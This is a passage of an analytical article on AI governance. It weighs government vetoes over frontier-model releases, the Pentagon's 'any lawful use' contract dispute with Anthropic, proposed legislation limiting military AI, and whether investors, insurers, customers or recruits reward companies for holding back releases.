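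A company couldn't end a legal requirement so easily, because it couldn't dismiss the regulator or rewrite the statute. Its American competitors would have to follow the same rules, but foreign ones wouldn't. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all work stopped for 90 days, a developer would lose a quarter to a half of that lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because the waiting period restricts only one use of the new model, but it would recur with each big advance. Amodei would combine the rules with tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips.

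Opponents worry about who would hold so much power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI with human interests and nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. That is a little unfair, since the June proposal called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but Amodei didn't explain how that protection would work.

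The Pentagon dispute makes this objection much stronger. A government that could block any release could have held up Anthropic's next model until the company accepted "any lawful use", without calling it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could have sued, but a few months' delay might have hurt it badly before a judge ruled. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, meet a deadline and ignore a developer's contract terms and political statements. The courts would also have to hear appeals quickly.

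A regulator might also be wrong about the risks. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is difficult to control. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case. They warn that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

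Their argument supports a stricter rule rather than leaving the decision to companies, which face the same uncertainty and have more reason to be optimistic. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. A ban would leave less to a regulator's judgement about each model, but somebody would still have to decide which models it covered.

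Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, which would help them at first, but a challenger would face the full requirements just as it became a serious rival. Charlie Bullock, policy director at the research group LawAI, is suspicious because, he says, the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block only models that posed imminent catastrophic harm.

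A veto with such a high threshold might never apply to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults were worrying but not catastrophic. Amodei's November essay takes a different position. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law shouldn't protect a company from liability. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills anyway.

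### Protecting a supplier's refusal

A government veto over releases would not help a supplier whose customer is the government. Federal purchasing policy has moved towards removing suppliers' limits on use. Hegseth's January order requires defence contracts to allow "any lawful use". In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a similar clause for AI systems. It would let agencies use a system for any lawful purpose and forbid the system from refusing work because of the supplier's policies. If the clause were adopted, a company that insisted on a contractual veto would struggle to sell to civilian agencies too.

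Congress could instead put the limits into law. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI to kill without human authorisation or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that autonomous weapons be required to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

Such a law would solve the substitution problem, because the department would face the same limit whichever model it bought. It would also address the department's complaint about unelected executives. The "any lawful use" clause could stay in every contract, since a prohibited use would no longer be lawful. But the law would protect only the limits that a majority in Congress supported, and a company with a different objection would be in the same position as Anthropic was in February.

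A more modest reform would let the department buy elsewhere but forbid it to punish a supplier for openly insisting on contract terms. Congress could amend the 2018 supply-chain law to require evidence of deception or sabotage, which is roughly how Judge Henderson already reads it. A supplier that insisted on its terms would still lose the contract, but the government could no longer use that law to cut it off from defence contractors' work as well.

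### Do investors, insurers or customers reward restraint?

If refusing releases brought in enough business, a veto would need less legal protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this could happen because hospitals, banks and ministries have to defend the decisions they make with AI. A developer that can show who checked a model, and who could have blocked its release, gives these buyers evidence for that defence. The researchers accept that this works only if buyers ask for such evidence. Otherwise, the first company to build such a system pays for it and gets nothing back.

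The most direct evidence that responsible practices are rewarded comes from recruitment. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them about it. He adds that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and Mowshowitz notes that applicants have a reason to praise Anthropic's values. Still, a company that abolished a veto its researchers cared about would risk losing some of them.

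Members of the public who started using Claude during the Pentagon dispute could reward Anthropic because they had nothing to lose by displeasing the government. But each of them was a less valuable customer than the defence contractors that became more cautious.

Investors haven't clearly rewarded or punished restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI could both still raise money after holding back, but Anthropic could also raise money after it dropped its promise to pause. Both companies were growing too fast to tell from this what a refusal was worth to shareholders. Rosenbacke and colleagues want large funds to ask every AI company who can stop a release, and to vote their shares based on the answers. This wouldn't achieve much at Anthropic, where public shareholders have too few votes.

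Insurers could give companies a more regular incentive by charging less to those with a tested power to block releases. In late 2025, some large American insurers were instead asking regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike. To offer a discount, insurers would have to judge which vetoes reduce losses, and they have very few past cases to work from.
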